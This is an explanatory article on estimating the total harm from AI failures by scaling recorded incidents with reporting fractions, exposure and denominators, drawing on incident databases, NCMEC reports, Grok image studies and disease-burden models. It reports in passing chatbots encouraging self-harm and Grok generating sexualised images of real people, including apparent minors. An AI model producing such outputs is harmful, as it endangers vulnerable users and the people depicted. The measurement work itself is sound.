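# Estimating total harm from observed AI failures with correction factors

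## How a count of AI failures becomes an estimate of total harm

Chatbots, search summaries, self-driving cars and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make automated decisions sometimes fail, and some of those failures injure people, cost them money or violate their rights. Nobody has counted all of this harm, so the total has to be estimated. Only some failures leave a record, such as a news story, a complaint, a crash report, a conversation that a developer's software flagged, or a wrong answer in a test. An estimator starts with the recorded failures and multiplies the count by one or more correction factors, each of which adjusts for something missing from the record. Epidemiologists have long used this method for diseases that doctors under-report.

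The calculation is simple multiplication, but the factors are hard to determine. Some rest on careful measurement and others are little better than guesses, and a reader who sees only the final total cannot tell which are which.

### Failure, incident and harm

A *failure* is an output or action that an AI system should not have produced, whether or not it hurt anyone. *Harm* is damage to a person, a group or property. An *incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

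Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine. This is a failure, but it causes no harm if the user spots the mistake. If she takes the dose and falls ill, the failure has caused harm. If she then tells a journalist, and an editor enters the story in a database of AI incidents, the harm also becomes an incident. Most failures probably cause no harm, and plenty of harm never enters a database because the victim tells nobody or never learns that an AI system contributed.

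Published sources disagree on what counts as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reserves "incident" for actual harm, and its *Name it to tame it* calls an event that could have done damage but did not a "hazard". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents too, and use "issue" and "flaw" for a defect in the system that has not yet led to an event. They noted in July 2025 that no consensus definition had emerged. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, also distinguishes alleged harms, even those backed by a legal theory, from harms that happened. An analyst who starts from a list of incidents therefore has to find out how many entries are near misses or unproven claims before treating the list as a count of harm.

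### Two routes to a total

The *report-based route* begins with cases that somebody has recorded. The number of these is the *starting count*. The *reporting fraction* is the share of real cases that reach the record, and the estimator divides by it:

total harm = recorded cases ÷ reporting fraction

To estimate total harm, the recorded count is multiplied by the reciprocal of the fraction of cases that get recorded. This reciprocal is called the *multiplier*. In an invented example, a database holds 50 injuries from some kind of AI system. If one injury in 10 reaches the database, the multiplier is 10 and the total is 500. If one in 50 does, the multiplier is 50 and the total is 2,500. The totals differ fivefold because of the recorded fraction, which is not in the database.

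Errors in the reporting fraction matter more when the fraction is small. If the true fraction is 80% and the estimator assumes 90%, the total is 56 instead of 63, which hardly matters. If the true fraction is 1% and the estimator assumes 2%, the total is 2,500 instead of 5,000, so an error of one percentage point halves the estimate. The multiplier also enlarges any mistakes in the starting count. At a multiplier of 10, ten duplicate entries among the 50 add 100 nonexistent injuries to the total.

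The *rate-based route* needs no reports. It begins with how often the system fails, usually from a test or a sample of real use, and scales that up by *exposure*, which Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define as the opportunity for harm to occur. Exposure might be a number of conversations, miles or decisions. A last factor covers the step from failure to harm:

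total harm = failure rate × exposure × probability that a failure causes harm

If a chatbot gives a billion responses a year and 2 in every 100,000 are dangerous, it produces 20,000 failures a year. If one in 100 of those failures injures someone, there are 200 injuries, but if one in 1,000 does, there are 20. The units have to match, so a failure rate per response must be multiplied by the number of responses, not the number of users.

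Journalists used part of this method in 2026 for Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the startup Oumi, working for the New York Times, ran 4,326 searches with questions from a standard benchmark and found 91% of the summaries correct in the latest round. TechSpot applied an error rate of about one in 10 to Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year and reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, used the same test and search volume but estimated about 225 billion false summaries a year, or some 26 million an hour.

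TechSpot's figure and Chandler's total differ mostly because they imply different exposure, meaning the share of searches that produce an Overview. TechSpot's figure holds only if every search produces one. Nine per cent of 5 trillion searches is 450 billion, so Chandler's total matches a case where only half of searches do. The failure rate is also open to dispute, since Google objected that the benchmark does not reflect what people actually search for. Both totals leave out how often a failure causes harm. One error in the test gave a museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986. Multiplying such errors by trillions of searches gives an enormous number of failures, but we can learn very little from it about how many people were harmed.

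### What a raw count mixes together

It is tempting to skip the factors and simply watch whether the recorded cases go up. Mengesha and colleagues explain why this fails. A raw count is the product of three things:

recorded cases = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting fraction

Suppose a chatbot has 50 recorded injuries one year and 100 the next. People may have used it twice as much, or each conversation may have become twice as dangerous. Or use and danger may have stayed the same while journalists became twice as likely to report an injury. The count would also double if use tripled and the danger per conversation fell by a third, even though the product would have become safer.

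Reported crashes of self-driving cars in the United States nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the crash rate seems to have fallen. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, using reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. They estimated that the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The mileage is less certain than the crash count because they estimated it from an industry association's figures and milestones announced by the operator Waymo, but the error would have to be large to reverse the result.

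That comparison works because the law keeps reporting fairly steady, which is not true of counts drawn from news coverage. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the monthly number of self-driving incidents in a news-based database with the collisions that companies had to report to California's motor vehicle department, from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late reporting, did not produce a statistically significant match. The weak match is partly to be expected, because the database had only zero to four cases a month, which leaves a lot of room for chance, and it included some crashes outside California and some Tesla crashes under human supervision. Still, anyone using the news-based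 count to judge when collisions were rising would have done little better than by guessing.

The reporting fraction can also change over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, public attention to AI brings in more reports, but growing familiarity makes any single mishap less newsworthy. The paper tentatively suggests that the second effect is stronger. Coverage varies between companies too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosures, warns that databases built on media reports overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

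The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites these often-quoted figures, calls such counts severe underestimates, and also reads the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety assurance. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second needs other evidence, because growth in use or press attention could produce the same rise without any change in how well people check the systems.

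A single year's total can be estimated from reports using only the reporting fraction, because the true number of cases already reflects both exposure and harm per use. Those two need to be estimated separately to judge whether a system is becoming safer or is safer than a rival.

### Who wants the totals

Insurers perhaps have the most direct need for estimates of total harm, because to set a premium they must know how often losses occur and how large they are. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that this information is missing for AI and proposes a federal incident database to supply it. Regulators want totals to decide which harms deserve rules and inspections first. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reviewed current practice and found repeated calls for guidance on monitoring incidents after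 release. Developers can use totals to check whether a safeguard worked and decide which failure to fix next.

Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk. Interviewees in government thought that even a lower bound on total harm would help with risk assessments. Those in campaigning organisations expected evidence of increasing harm to make their case more persuasive to the few decision-makers who matter. Journalists can use a total to give readers a sense of scale.

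Some of these decisions need more accurate estimates than others. A regulator choosing between two problems can use an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten if one problem does a thousand times more harm than the other. But an insurer whose premium is too low by a factor of ten will soon have to leave that business.

### Measured factors and assumed ones

The formula does not show which factors were measured and which were assumed. A factor is *measured* if somebody has observed it in the setting where the estimator wants to use it, and *assumed* if the estimator has guessed it, picked a round number, or carried it over from another setting.

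Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems, so the count is multiplied by only about 1.1 to estimate the total. The multiplier can be much larger for fraud. Mengesha and colleagues considered investment scams of a type that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, for which its complaint centre received about 42,000 complaints in 2024. Surveys of consumer fraud victims between 2005 and 2017 had found that only around 4.8% complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. That suggests a multiplier of about 20 and roughly 850,000 victims. However, the surveys covered mass-market fraud in general, so applying the 4.8% to AI-assisted scams in 2024 is an assumption, and Mengesha and colleagues rated their confidence in the estimate as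 low.

A *proxy* is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters because it is easier to observe. Using one requires a different kind of assumption, that the proxy follows the quantity it replaces. Nobody knows how many deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) are in circulation, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars", a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake programs had collected on the code-sharing site GitHub. How closely stars follow the number of fakes that reach a victim is unknown, so they describe their results as a picture of reporting relative to the availability of tools, not of risk.

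Readers can also introduce a proxy by treating a total as a count of harm when it measures something else. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied this by roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. Both inputs are based on some measurement, although OpenAI cautions that with events this rare, small changes in method can shift the result considerably. The 1.2 million is an estimate of how many people show signs of distress. It would be a poor proxy for the number harmed by ChatGPT, because many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot and some may have got help from it.

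Most real estimates combine both kinds of factor. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They estimated the number of weekly US chatbot users, assumed that 0.15% of them sought such support, and multiplied by the share of responses that fell short, which they put at about 60% until July 2025 and lower afterwards. This gave about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

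The 0.15% is OpenAI's figure for its own users in 2025, and applying it to 2024 and to other companies' chatbots is an assumption. The 60% is less well supported. It derives from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, which OpenAI selects because they are likely to provoke bad responses, and OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The true share is probably lower, possibly much lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the totals would shrink in proportion, even if the other factors, such as the number of users, were exact.

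When the same researchers searched a news-based incident database for matching cases in 2024, they found two, both suicides. A reporting fraction makes sense only when the recorded cases and the total are counts of the same thing. Dividing 2 by 2.4 million would not give a reporting fraction, because the database entries are deaths and the 2.4 million are conversations, most of which presumably ended with nobody dead or injured.

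## Choosing what to count and finding a starting count

An estimator has to choose what to count before looking for data, to avoid comparing deaths with conversations as in the self-harm example. The question "How much harm do chatbots do to people in distress?" is too vague to answer because it doesn't specify whether to count deaths or conversations.

### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues propose writing the question in a fixed form: among whom, exposed to what, how many events, in what period? They modelled it on a template that doctors use to frame clinical questions. Their question about chatbots and self-harm has these parts:

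- among whom: conversations between US users and conversational AI systems
- exposed to what: the user is seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- how many events: conversations in which the AI system encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them
- in what period: a calendar year

As the example shows, "whom" need not mean people. Conversations, pieces of content or whole systems can fill the same place.

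The event in this question is a failure, because the reply counts whether or not the user comes to harm. An analyst interested in deaths would need a different question, such as how many US residents died by suicide in a given year after a chatbot encouraged them.

The choice of event can greatly change the count. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. An editor could reasonably enter the whole episode in a database as one incident, but counting images would give about 160,000 in a day at that rate. The number of people depicted would presumably be smaller than the number of images, because users can make many pictures of the same person.

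Deciding when a harm occurred can be just as hard. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care. An analyst who wants a yearly figure has to decide which year to count each family in, and whether to count the scandal as one case or as one case per family.

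A question can also be too narrow for the available data. If an analyst asks only about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, a search will find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived an attempt. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may need widening. This is sensible, but widening the question changes what is being estimated. We can infer little about teenagers from an estimate for people of all ages unless we know what share of the cases involved teenagers.

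### Choosing the denominator

A count becomes a rate when we divide it by exposure. The unit of exposure is the *denominator*, and for many AI systems there are several to choose from. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes three candidates for AI in hospitals:

- each model output, such as a risk score or an alert, even if no clinician ever sees it
- each assisted decision, where the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds
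- each patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way

A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the three rates can differ greatly. Suppose AI systems contribute to 12 injuries at a hospital in one year and 18 in the next. Between the two years, the hospital switches on many more background alerts, most of which nobody reads.

| Denominator | Exposure, year 1 | Injuries per 10,000, year 1 | Exposure, year 2 | Injuries per 10,000, year 2 |
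|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 4,000,000 | 0.03 | 8,000,000 | 0.0225 |
| Assisted decision | 60,000 | 2 | 72,000 | 2.5 |
| Patient encounter | 20,000 | 6 | 20,000 | 9 |

In the first year, the rate per encounter is 200 times the rate per output. Injuries per output fell by a quarter, so the vendor could truthfully advertise a safer product. But injuries per encounter, which a patient would care about, rose by half.

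This hospital's total is 12 injuries in the first year whichever row we use, but the choice matters when an estimator applies the rate elsewhere. Suppose a second hospital has the same 20,000 encounters but only 1,000,000 outputs. The first-year rate per output predicts 3 injuries there, while the rate per encounter predicts 12. To choose between them, the estimator needs to know how the injuries happen. If patients are hurt mainly when a clinician acts on bad advice, the assisted decision is the natural unit, because an unread alert can't cause that kind of harm.

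Often nobody has recorded the most suitable denominator. Santoro notes that most electronic health records do not mark which decisions involved AI, so patient encounters are the easiest denominator to approximate. He also warns that a rate per assisted decision, even a well-measured one, cannot show that AI caused the bad outcomes. Some patients would have fared badly anyway, so finding how many bad outcomes AI added requires a comparison with unassisted care. The invented example avoided this problem by assuming that we already knew which injuries AI had contributed to.

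Hiring software raises a similar difficulty. According to a Harvard Business School report that Santoro cites, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems. But estimating wrongful rejections requires the number of hiring decisions that AI shaped, which employers do not have to disclose.

For deliberate attacks, even a large set of records can give a misleading denominator. Mengesha and colleagues asked what share of large financial organisations suffer a data breach when criminals attack them with AI's help. They consulted yearly breach reports from the telecoms company Verizon, in which about 87% of incidents at large financial organisations were confirmed breaches in one year and about 96% in the next. These shares are probably so high because large firms deal with failed attacks internally and bring in outside investigators mainly when data has gone missing.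 The failed attacks are then absent from the denominator, which makes attacks look much more successful than they are.

### Four tiers of evidence

After settling the question, the estimator can look for numbers. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for harm and the evidence for exposure separately into four tiers, then use the weaker of the two to determine how much confidence to place in a comparison.

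Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as a registry of drug side effects or the crash reports that companies must file. In tier 2 no single source is complete, so the analyst combines partial sources and proxies, as the researchers did for self-harm conversations. In tier 3 public figures cannot support even a rough estimate, so the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the case falls into tier 4 and the analyst gives no estimate.

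Giving no estimate is useful because it shows funders and regulators where data is missing. For example, Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they could not classify the trend in cyberattacks on large financial organisations. Breaches at organisations that Verizon could identify as large fell from 117 to 50 between the two years, but breaches at financial organisations of unknown size rose from 648 to 892, and no source separated out the attacks that used AI.

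The tiers describe the kind of source, which is only a rough guide to its accuracy. An official count can be badly wrong if the people filing reports disagree about what to count.

### What gets into an incident database

Most AI harms have no official count, so the usual starting point is a public database of news stories. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit the reports, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Neither is close to a random sample of harms.

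The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026. Contributors submit mostly news articles, and human editors combine reports of the same event into one entry. Of 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named people, most of whom seem to submit stories they come across, so the reading habits of a small group influence what the database contains. Its editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event". Paeth and colleagues explain that this includes cases such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

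The OECD monitor uses software to group news articles about the same event, then uses language models to sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The monitor listed 5,312 hazards and 9,218 incidents, about six times as many incidents as the volunteer database. Much of that gap may come from the method, because the software processes news in four-day windows and can count an event again when a lawsuit or verdict brings it back into the news months later.

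Before either database can include a harm, the harm has to pass four filters, each of which removes some cases:

- Detection: somebody has to be able to notice the harm. A job applicant whom an algorithm unfairly rejects may see only a polite refusal. Hospitals may miss harms too, since *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US drug and device regulator have a plan for monitoring after release.
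- Attribution: somebody has to recognise that an AI system was involved. The victim of a phone scam may never learn that the voice was synthetic.
- Recording: somebody has to make a record, and the record has to survive.
- Disclosure: the record has to reach a person who reports it. If a company settles a complaint in private, it probably won't.

Mengesha and colleagues add two steps: the database must then pick up the report, and its editors must judge that it fits their definition.

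Losses at the four filters multiply, so if half of all cases pass each filter, one in 16 gets through all four and the multiplier is 16. If 90% pass each filter, the multiplier is about 1.5, and if 20% pass, it is 625. These percentages are invented, but they show why a single multiplier for a whole database makes little sense. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car is likely to pass every filter, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may harm far more people without producing a news story. If an estimator multiplies every category by the same number, the total will still contain too many crashes and too few unfair credit scores.

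The filters can also change more for some kinds of harm than for others. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents involving people's interactions with chatbots rose. AI systems may have discriminated less that year, or journalists may have shifted their coverage to chatbots, and we can't tell which from the database.

Some reports in the database also lack important details. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, explained that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the coverage implicates Facebook's owner Meta but usually doesn't name the tool the scammers used. A count of incidents per developer would therefore be too low for developers whose tools criminals can use without leaving a trace.

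### Composite and duplicate entries

The number of cases in a news database is a safe minimum for the true number only if every recorded case is real, fits the question and appears once. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases to set such a minimum, but their count of chatbot self-harm cases shows how easily these conditions can fail.

They had a language model read each entry in the AI Incident Database, decide whether it matched their question, and assign low and high figures for the number of harms it described. A program then added up the figures for the matching entries. The total for 2024 was two, the suicides already mentioned, and the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Taken literally, these totals mean that the number of harms grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

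The 2025 range came from only 12 entries. Six described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave bad responses. The other three were *composite entries*, which describe a pattern or a statistic instead of a single event. One covered a warning from the American Psychological Association about the companion app Character.AI. The other two produced almost the entire increase. One of these covered a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed to promote various harms, including self-harm.

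OpenAI's statement and the assessment of personas don't belong in the count. The statement measures exposure, because it concerns users who may be at risk. The assessment concerned personas, and a single persona may have had many conversations or none. The safety tests are doubtful too, because the testers were presumably not seeking support for themselves.

The count of individual cases alone rises from 2 to 6. This is far more believable than a 5,000-fold increase, but the numbers are too small to show a trend. The researchers' own procedure calls for abstaining when either year has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had two. They still describe the database figures as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate. The figures do, but they are weak support because two composite entries produced most of the rise.

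The OECD monitor had the same problem and many more duplicates. The language model found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case with one victim remained for 2024, and three cases with a harm count of four remained for 2025. Someone who treated the 77 entries as 77 cases and applied a multiplier of 20 would report 1,540 cases instead of 60.

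Mengesha and colleagues compared the language model's choice of entries with the choices of four human readers, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model agreed with the humans slightly better (0.81) than they agreed with each other (0.68), although the researchers caution that the test was too small to prove much. This check would not have prevented the figure of 110,025, because it covered only whether an entry matched the question, and the problem was the number of harms assigned to each matching entry.

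Editors can have good reasons to keep composite entries. Paeth and colleagues explain that their database exists to help prevent similar incidents from recurring, and an entry on a long disinformation campaign or a harm spread across society can serve that purpose. Journalists also often merge separate events into one story, leaving editors without the details needed to separate them. An estimator should therefore read the entries behind a starting count, keep individual cases, and set statistics aside for other parts of the calculation.

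### A count that rose because a company scanned its data

Official reports can mislead in the same way. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, most of which come from technology companies. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 22-fold rise in the last year could easily be mistaken for evidence that AI systems had started producing abuse images on a vast scale.

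Most of the rise came from Amazon AI Services checking its training data. It filed about 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* confirms that these concerned possible abuse material in datasets for training AI. Amazon had scanned billions of items from the public web using software that compares files with a database of known abuse images. A spokesperson said in NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material* that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

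Nearly all of the reports were also false alarms. Amazon says it flagged 1,098,047 items, of which human reviewers confirmed only 4,376, or 0.4%. It retracted the other 1,093,671 and gave the same figures in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the company deliberately set the software to flag too much rather than too little. The 0.4% comes from Amazon's own review. Outsiders could hardly have checked it from the original reports, which contained neither the files nor the digital fingerprints that would identify them.

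Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces a months-long misunderstanding of AI-related report counts to a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI" on the reporting form. Some companies ticked it for an image that AI had made, others for a user's attempt to make one, and Amazon for old images found in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times gave a count of 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

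Without Amazon's reports, the rounded 2025 figures still leave about 400,000, roughly six times the whole 2024 count, and some of that rise may well be real. However, more than 133,000 of those reports had too little information to show how AI was involved, and another 12,000 concerned training data at other companies. NCMEC's published breakdown covers only 2025, so we cannot tell which kinds of report grew.

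The breakdown shows how much the starting count depends on the question. More than 7,000 reports in 2025 concerned users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. The count rises to more than 182,000 if it also includes attempts to generate such material and cases where users gave an AI system an existing abuse file to alter or engage with. Counting every report with a connection to AI gives 1.5 million, over 200 times the narrowest count.

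Changes in the law can raise a count too. NCMEC received 323% more reports of child sex trafficking in 2025 than in 2024, whether or not AI was involved, after a 2024 law first required companies to report it. NCMEC regards the new figures as a more realistic picture of the crime, which suggests the reporting fraction increased.

Even after false alarms are removed, the companies' reports miss many cases. Between 2023 and 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 of the images and videos they submitted as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff put more than 158,000 in that category. Some of the 158,000 may be copies, since only 48% of all the images and 28% of all the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. The staff's figure, with copies removed, is a better starting count for estimating how many AI-generated files exist, but it would still need a multiplier for the files that nobody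 reported.

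## Working out a multiplier for unreported cases

After removing duplicates and false alarms from a starting count, the estimator still has to account for cases that nobody recorded. This requires the reporting fraction, the share of cases that get recorded, which has to be estimated from evidence outside the list. That evidence can be a random sample, studies of how cases get lost before they are recorded, a survey, or a second list. Random samples give the most trustworthy multipliers and second lists usually give the least trustworthy, though a good survey can be more reliable than studies that measure the stages of loss badly. An estimator who has none of these can only assume a factor.

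### Random sampling

An estimator who examines a random sample sets the fraction herself. If she draws n items from a full set of N and finds c cases among them, then

estimated total = c × N ÷ n

The multiplier is N ÷ n. She knows it without having to study anybody's reporting habits, because she chose n and counted N.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used this method in January 2026 to estimate how many sexualised images Grok had posted on the social network X over 11 days from 29 December. Grok had posted about 4.6 million images in that time. The CCDH drew 20,000 at random and classified them with the help of an AI tool. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 probably showed children. Dividing 4.6 million by 20,000 gives a multiplier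 of 230. The CCDH evidently used an unrounded total, since its estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 of children are both about 231 times the sample counts.

Chance alone could make the estimate based on the 101 images wrong by a fifth, but the estimate for all sexualised images by only 1%. For a rare category, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so the 101 images have a standard error of about 10. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 81 to 121 in the sample, or 19,000 to 28,000 in the full set. The same calculation for all sexualised images, using the formula for a common category, gives 2.97 to 3.03 million.

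Sampling is much less useful for even rarer harms. If the CCDH had searched for something 100 times rarer than the images of children, it would have expected to find one case. Finding none would not have ruled out cases in the full set, because the 95% upper limit for a random sample with no cases is about three, which here corresponds to about 700 in the full set.

These ranges account only for sampling error, and other estimates for Grok differ by far more. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images for the New York Times and found that at least 41% were sexualised. The CCDH's figure was 65%, with a sampling error of under one percentage point. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, before the CCDH's period ended,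 found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images. Most of the disagreement probably comes from definitions, because the Times counted only images of women and meant its figure to be conservative, while the CCDH also counted men and children and included anyone in swimwear.

The multiplier also applies only to the set that was sampled, which MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes as images posted publicly on X. The 3 million excludes any images that users made privately in Grok's own app or website. It also isn't an estimate of the number of victims. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures generated only from text descriptions.

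Within those limits, this method gives about as good a multiplier as one can get. It works when someone has a complete set of records, such as a developer with its conversation logs. Most harms have no such records, so the estimator has to find out how cases go unreported.

### A chain of stages

Epidemiologists often follow a disease from the first symptoms to the official register and estimate what share of cases survives each stage. With three stages,

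multiplier = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

where each p is the share of cases that pass a stage, *counted among those that passed the one before*.

Valley fever, or coccidioidomycosis, is an infection that people catch by inhaling fungal spores from dry soil, mainly in Arizona and California. US health authorities recorded 20,003 cases in 2019. Williams, Benedict and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated Burden of Coccidioidomycosis*, estimated that 273,000 people had fallen ill, nearly 14 times as many. A case enters the record only if the patient seeks care, a doctor makes the right diagnosis and somebody reports it. The researchers set separate shares for severe cases, meaning patients who went to hospital, and for mild ones. They also divided the states by how common the fungus is. Multiplying out their central values gives these factors:

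| States | Mild: seek care × diagnosed × reported | Multiplier | Severe: seek care × diagnosed × reported | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona and California | 30% × 38% × 80% | 11 | 99% × 80% × 80% | 1.6 |
| Five states with some fungus | 30% × 20% × 32% | 52 | 99% × 45% × 32% | 7 |
| All others | 30% × 8% × 13% | 321 | 99% × 25% × 13% | 31 |

Separating mild and severe cases matters because severely ill patients are more likely both to seek care and to be correctly diagnosed. In Arizona and California, about a tenth of the estimated cases were severe. Across everyone who is ill, 37% seek care, and doctors would correctly diagnose 42% if all of them did. With 80% reporting, that gives a multiplier of 8.0. But severe cases make up more than a tenth of the patients doctors see, and doctors correctly diagnose 49% of those patients, which lowers the multiplier to 6.9. The published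 result for these states is lower again, with one case in 6 recorded, at least partly because the full model also removes recorded cases that had no symptoms.

None of the shares is known exactly, so the researchers gave each a distribution of plausible values. Their program repeated the multiplication 100,000 times, each time drawing a random value for each share. The middle 95% of the results ran from 206,000 to 360,000 cases.

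This range is only as reliable as the distributions behind it, and few of those in the table rest on measurement. The 80% comes from Arizona's health department, which matched its case records against positive tests from a large commercial laboratory. The researchers found no published values for care-seeking, correct diagnosis, or reporting in the other states, so they asked 17 experts, 15 of whom were co-authors of the paper. The 30% is therefore a judgement about how many mildly ill people see a doctor. These experts probably know more about the disease than anyone else, but doctors never meet the mildly ill people who don't seek care. If the true share were 20%, the estimate of mild cases would rise by half.

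The estimate also relies most on guesses where surveillance is weakest. The states in the last row of the table contributed 103,000 of the 273,000 cases, and surveillance there captured only about one case in 123. Many of these states do not require doctors to report the disease, so the researchers had to estimate even the starting count from rates in similar states that do.

The multiplier for a disease can also change from one year to the next. Shankar, Rodríguez-Acosta and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating dengue under-reporting in Puerto Rico using a multiplier model*, built a chain for dengue, a viral illness that mosquitoes spread, covering 2005 to 2010:

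corrected cases = reported cases × (1 ÷ A) × (1 ÷ B) × C × D × (1 ÷ E)

- A is the share of true cases that the laboratory test detects, about 98% for one test and 56% for the other.
- B allows for blood samples that the laboratory could not test. The researchers set it to 1 because there were so few.
- C applies to inconclusive samples and is the share that would have been positive with a proper sample.
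- D is the rate of cases at clinics with dedicated dengue staff, divided by the rate that ordinary reporting finds.
- E is the share of doctors who report outpatients with suspected dengue, between 51% and 62%. The formula for hospital patients leaves it out.

For hospital patients, the overall multiplier was 8.7 in 2008 and 5.3 in 2010, when there was an epidemic. The model corrects the 3,941 hospital cases recorded in 2010 to about 20,700. Using the 2008 multiplier would have given about 34,000.

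The yearly results differ because the laboratory's mix of tests and its share of inconclusive samples changed, while Shankar and colleagues kept the same ranges for the five factors. Their model therefore cannot show whether doctors reported more diligently during the epidemic. The underlying data suggest that reporting did vary. In the town of Patillas, D for outpatients was about 12 in one year and 35 in another, and even higher in two years that the researchers left out to keep their estimate conservative.

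The definition of a case made an even bigger difference. Doctors reported 1,266 outpatients with dengue in 2010. The corrected total was 94,400 when the researchers included everyone whose medical records suggested dengue, such as patients whose blood was sent for a dengue test, and 27,000 when they included only patients with a completed dengue form.

For AI harms, the natural stages would be the four filters of detection, attribution, recording and disclosure. Disclosure may be the easiest to measure, because a company or regulator could copy Arizona's approach and check how many complaints in its own files appeared in a public database.

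### Comparison with a survey or a blood-test study

A survey can replace the whole chain with a single comparison:

multiplier = cases in the population according to the survey ÷ cases in the record

*New Methodology for Estimating the Burden of Infectious Diseases in Europe* (Kretzschmar, Mangen and colleagues, 2012) describes how a European project obtained its factors this way. The researchers took the rate of a disease from a study of the general population, preferably one that questioned people in the community or tested their blood for signs of infection, and compared it with the official count. The resulting factor covers both *under-ascertainment*, where sick people never see a doctor, and *under-reporting*, where they do but the case is misdiagnosed or not reported. Researchers don't need to know how many cases are missed at each stage. The multiplier of about 20 for investment scams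 in the first section is of the same kind, because it came from surveys of fraud victims.

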